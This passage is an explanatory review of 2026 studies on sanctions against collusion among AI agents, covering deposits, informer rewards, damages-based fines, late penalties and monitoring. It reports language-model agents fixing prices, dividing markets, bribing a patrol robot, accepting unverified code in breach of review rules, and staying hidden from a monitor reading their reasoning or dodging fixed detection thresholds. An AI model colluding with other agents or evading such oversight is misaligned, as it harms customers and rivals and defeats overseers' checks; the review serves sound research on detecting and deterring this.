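The design also assumes an honest manager. Smart contracts move the money according to the manager's verdict. The manager keeps the deposit from every report it rejects, so a dishonest manager would profit by rejecting true reports. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a dishonest manager could damage the system without help from colluding agents. On a blockchain without a manager, a large enough coalition of validators could block the penalty.

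### Simulated agents and robot arms

Liu and colleagues simulated ten agents that chose tasks from a shared pool. Each task paid 100 and each agent's deposit was 1,000. Without collusion, the agents completed 70.5 percent of the tasks. When two agents colluded to block the others' way, the figure fell to 62.3 percent, and it returned to 70.5 percent when one of them informed. The researchers had decided in advance that one colluder would inform, so the simulation shows the effect of a report but not whether an agent would choose to make one.

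A separate test let language models decide whether to collude. With no deposit, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 colluded every time. At the least random setting, Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. At the most random setting, collusion by all three models fell close to zero only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000.

A deposit of 1,000 is enough for 1,000 tasks only if the profit per task is 2 or less, according to the researchers' formula. The models probably gave up collusion at smaller deposits than the theory requires, which suggests they were not simply calculating their profits.

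The design worked less well without anonymity or rewards for informers. At a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek colluded 63 percent of the time under the full rules and 85 percent when informers were not anonymous. At a deposit of 500, removing the reward for informing raised GPT-5.4's collusion rate from 53 to 67 percent. Without the reward, DeepSeek's collusion rose again at very large deposits, reaching 53 percent at 4,000, although a larger possible loss should have made collusion less attractive.

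In a physical test, two robot arms competed to pick up two red blocks while a small robot car patrolled the area. Language models controlled all three. Without the deposit rule, the left arm offered the car a share of its profits for blocking the right arm, then took both blocks. The car also tried to auction its help to the two arms. Once the rule applied, the models refused to collude and several offered to report others. Liu and colleagues describe these responses but give no success rates for the physical trials.

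### Fines that grow with the overcharge

Sellers can also keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. There may then be no plan to report, but a regulator can still respond to the prices themselves, with either a fixed fine or damages that grow with the overcharge.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, takes the distinction from a 2005 model of cartels by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, fixed fines alone do not change the price at which a cartel eventually settles, but damages lower it. For example, suppose two sellers together earn 100 at a high price and 130 at a very high one, and a regulator catches them 20 percent of the time. A fixed fine of 200 costs them 40 on average at either price, so they still prefer the very high one. Now suppose they must instead pay three times the overcharge, which is 40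 at the high price and 120 at the very high one:

| | High price | Very high price |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before penalties | 100 | 130 |
| Average earnings with a fixed fine | 60 | 90 |
| Average earnings with triple damages | 76 | 58 |

When damages apply, the sellers are better off charging the lower of the two prices. Many slashing rules resemble the fixed fine because they take a set percentage of the stake regardless of how much the offender gained.

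Garra tested damages, but not fixed fines, on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. Each agent set a price for 300 rounds, seeing past prices and its own sales and profits. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone, was $1.47. A monopolist controlling both sellers would have charged $1.93. One version of the prompt told agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability. With that version, the average prices in the last 50 rounds were:

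| Market | Average price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | $1.73 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that a regulator is watching | $1.58 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages deducted from profits | $1.51 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | $1.33 | 0 of 7 |

The third seller also lowered the competitive price to $1.39. With a second version of the prompt, which included a reminder that lower prices sell more, the average price was below the competitive level even without regulation.

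The damages worked even though the agents were given no explanation and saw only their reduced profits. A search of their written plans found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. In the simulated markets for product listings, by contrast, penalties had little effect unless they came with a warning. The reason may be that Garra's agents had 300 rounds to adjust a single number, while the sellers in those markets had five or six to work out which claims had hurt their sales.

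Even so, the damages did not make collusion unprofitable. Under Garra's formula, two sellers who both kept charging $1.73 would each have lost about $5 of their $31 profit per round, leaving $26, which is more than the $22 each would earn at the competitive price. The agents may have reacted to falling profits without finding the most profitable price. The result may also be partly due to chance, since it comes from seven runs of one model.

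### Small fines and large ones

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, reports a weaker result from the same pricing game. A second copy of the model acted as a "warden" and fined the sellers, usually a few percent of their profit. The average price fell only from $1.67 to $1.64, and with some prompts the fines did not reduce collusion.

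The size of the fines is a plausible reason. Without fines, each seller earned about $27.40 a round, $5.10 more than at the competitive price. A fine of 3 percent would take $0.80 of that gain. Garra's agents also paid only about 5 percent of their profit in the final rounds, after their prices had fallen, but they would have paid about 17 percent at the unregulated price.

The sellers in the position paper used a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which handled instructions badly. When the sellers were prompted to avoid collusion, their average price rose to $1.90, although profits fell. GPT-5.4 responded better to the same kind of instruction.

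Much larger fines reduced collusion in a different market. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of firms in a Cournot market, where each firm chooses how much of two products to make and the total supply determines the price. Firms can collude there by dividing the market so that each dominates one product. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as the firms, in same-model and mixed pairs.

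In one version of the market, the prompt contained a written ban on collusion. In another, a program looked for signs of market division and enforced a public schedule of penalties. A firm first received a warning, then a fine of 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the program could suspend it from the market. Good behaviour earned credits that reduced later fines. Each version ran 90 times:

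| | No rule | Ban in the prompt | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforced rule reduced the average score for all six pairings. The ban in the prompt did not work reliably, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it (3.6 against 2.9).

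The threat of a fine was not enough to secure compliance, as the program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings and acted in 81 of the 90 runs. Agents in this version also received a notice every round with their status, the penalties they faced and how to recover, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of losing money from that of repeated, specific feedback. The program also looked for the same patterns the researchers used to score collusion, so firms may have learned to avoid those patterns and found other ways to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

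### Penalties that arrive after a habit has formed

An agent usually loses its deposit some time after an offence, because someone must first detect the offence, prove it and wait for any challenge to end. By then the agents may have colluded many times. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what happens when incentives change after such repeated collusion.

Pairs of agents checked code and then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log, but the logs were far too long for the message channel, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything. But agents earned 10 points for each verdict that correctly reflected the quality of the work, and accepting usually earned the points. Cahyono counted a round as collusive when both agents accepted without the logs.

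Once a pair had done this twice, he saved its history and continued it under different conditions. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted, for 15 saved histories per model:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
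| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each unverified acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start collusion. After that, the agents' memory was enough to sustain it. The penalty cancelled the reward for a correct acceptance, but had no statistically significant effect without an explanation. An explanation helped GPT-6-Luna a great deal and the other two models much less.

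An operator might replace an agent whose deposit was slashed. When Cahyono erased one partner's memory after the reward stopped, the fresh agent always rejected unverified work, but the remaining colluder still accepted it in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh.

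Erasing both memories works, but it also erases any memory of the penalty, so the fresh agents can start colluding again if collusion is still rewarded. All 15 fresh pairs of DeepSeek agents did so. Changing the task was more reliable. After Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, former colluders accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

These agents could not follow the rule without rejecting good work, so accepting a summary was a fairly reasonable compromise. Agents that fix prices or hide fraud may respond differently. For slashing, the results suggest that a late penalty needs a clear explanation, and that the operator should remove whatever made the offence profitable.

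### When groups fall apart unaided

Some groups break up without any penalty, because a member gains more by cheating the others than by cooperating. Suppose each of two sellers earns 30 a round while both keep prices high. One that undercuts the other earns 40 that round, then 20 in every later round because its rival retaliates. Let *δ* be how much a seller values a dollar in the next round compared with one today. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if

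30 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 40 + 20*δ* / (1 − *δ*),

which means that *δ* must be at least 0.5. A less patient seller will cheat. An expected penalty of 5 in every round of joint high prices would reduce the 30 to 25 and raise the threshold to 0.75. A penalty can therefore break up a group of moderately patient sellers even if it takes only half of the 10 that each gains per round from colluding.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how differences between sellers affect collusion. Their agents, based on the model DeepSeek-R1, set prices repeatedly. The prompt made some of them patient by telling them to maximise profits over a long period:

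| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and a simpler program that learns by trial and error | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

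An agent with little data cannot tell whether its rival has cheated, so it cannot credibly threaten to retaliate. Differences in model size did not have this effect. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third patient seller raised prices further. The third seller in Garra's experiment lowered them, but it chose its prices at random and could not be drawn into cooperation.

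Agents can charge high prices even if none of them would retaliate against a price cut. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two markets. Of nine language models that they prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 retaliated, though other models wrote about price wars. GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

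Tran and Yu also trained small models by rewarding them for profit. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high. When two copies faced each other, each earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Neither responded to a 10 percent price cut, so either could have gained by undercutting the other, though neither did. Models trained against a rival that often undercut them learned to match its cuts. In the best-documented case, two copies earned almost the same profits as the other pair, but a 10 percent cut lost money. Copies enforced high prices in this way in only four of nine training runs.

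An observer who saw only prices could not tell the two pairs apart, but they need different remedies. A pair that matches price cuts will resist a member that tries to leave. If the sellers ignore each other's cuts, no threat sustains the collusion and there may be no agreement for an informer to report, so one seller could end the collusion just by experimenting with lower prices.

### What sanctions need from the agents

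Idowu and colleagues compared measures against human cartels with those available for AI agents. They list two open problems that affect any sanction. A regulator has to attribute the harm to particular agents, and those agents need an identity that lasts long enough for a penalty to matter.

Collusion is hard to attribute when sellers never communicate, and their written reasoning may not help. The position paper on certification describes a way to push a model towards competition or collusion by altering its internal activity. The sellers' extra profit ranged from 1 to 78 percent of what a monopoly would gain, but another model that read their reasoning judged collusion about equally likely throughout, at 32 to 34 percent. Harmful collusion can also look like useful cooperation. A slashing rule that relies on such evidence would risk missing offences and slashing agents that had committed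 none.

A lasting identity has to cover more than an account name. In Cahyono's experiment, the replacement agent kept its predecessor's name but none of its memory, so a penalty on that name would punish an agent with no record of the offence. Conversely, a colluder moved to a new account would keep its habits.

Informer rewards also require every agent to have its own interests, which Liu and colleagues assume. If one company owns all four colluders in the first example, the informer's gain of 300 comes from the company's other three deposits, so the company gains nothing from the report and loses the profits of collusion. If it owns three of the four, one can inform and gain 300 while the company's other two agents lose a total of 200. The company would then gain 100 at the outsider's expense, but would keep quiet if it expected its three agents to earn more than that by colluding.

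Copies of one model that work for different owners have separate deposits but may reason alike. An agent is sure of gaining 300 only if it alone informs. If all four copies make the same choice, either nobody informs or they all race to report. In a race, each has a one in four chance of gaining 300 and a three in four chance of losing 100, for an average gain of zero. If each copy expects the others to decide as it does, keeping quiet is better whenever collusion is profitable.

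Requiring agents to use different models would not by itself prevent collusion. Mixed pairs divided the Cournot market about as often as pairs of the same model. When Cahyono replaced one colluder with a new agent of a different model and kept the reward in place, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.
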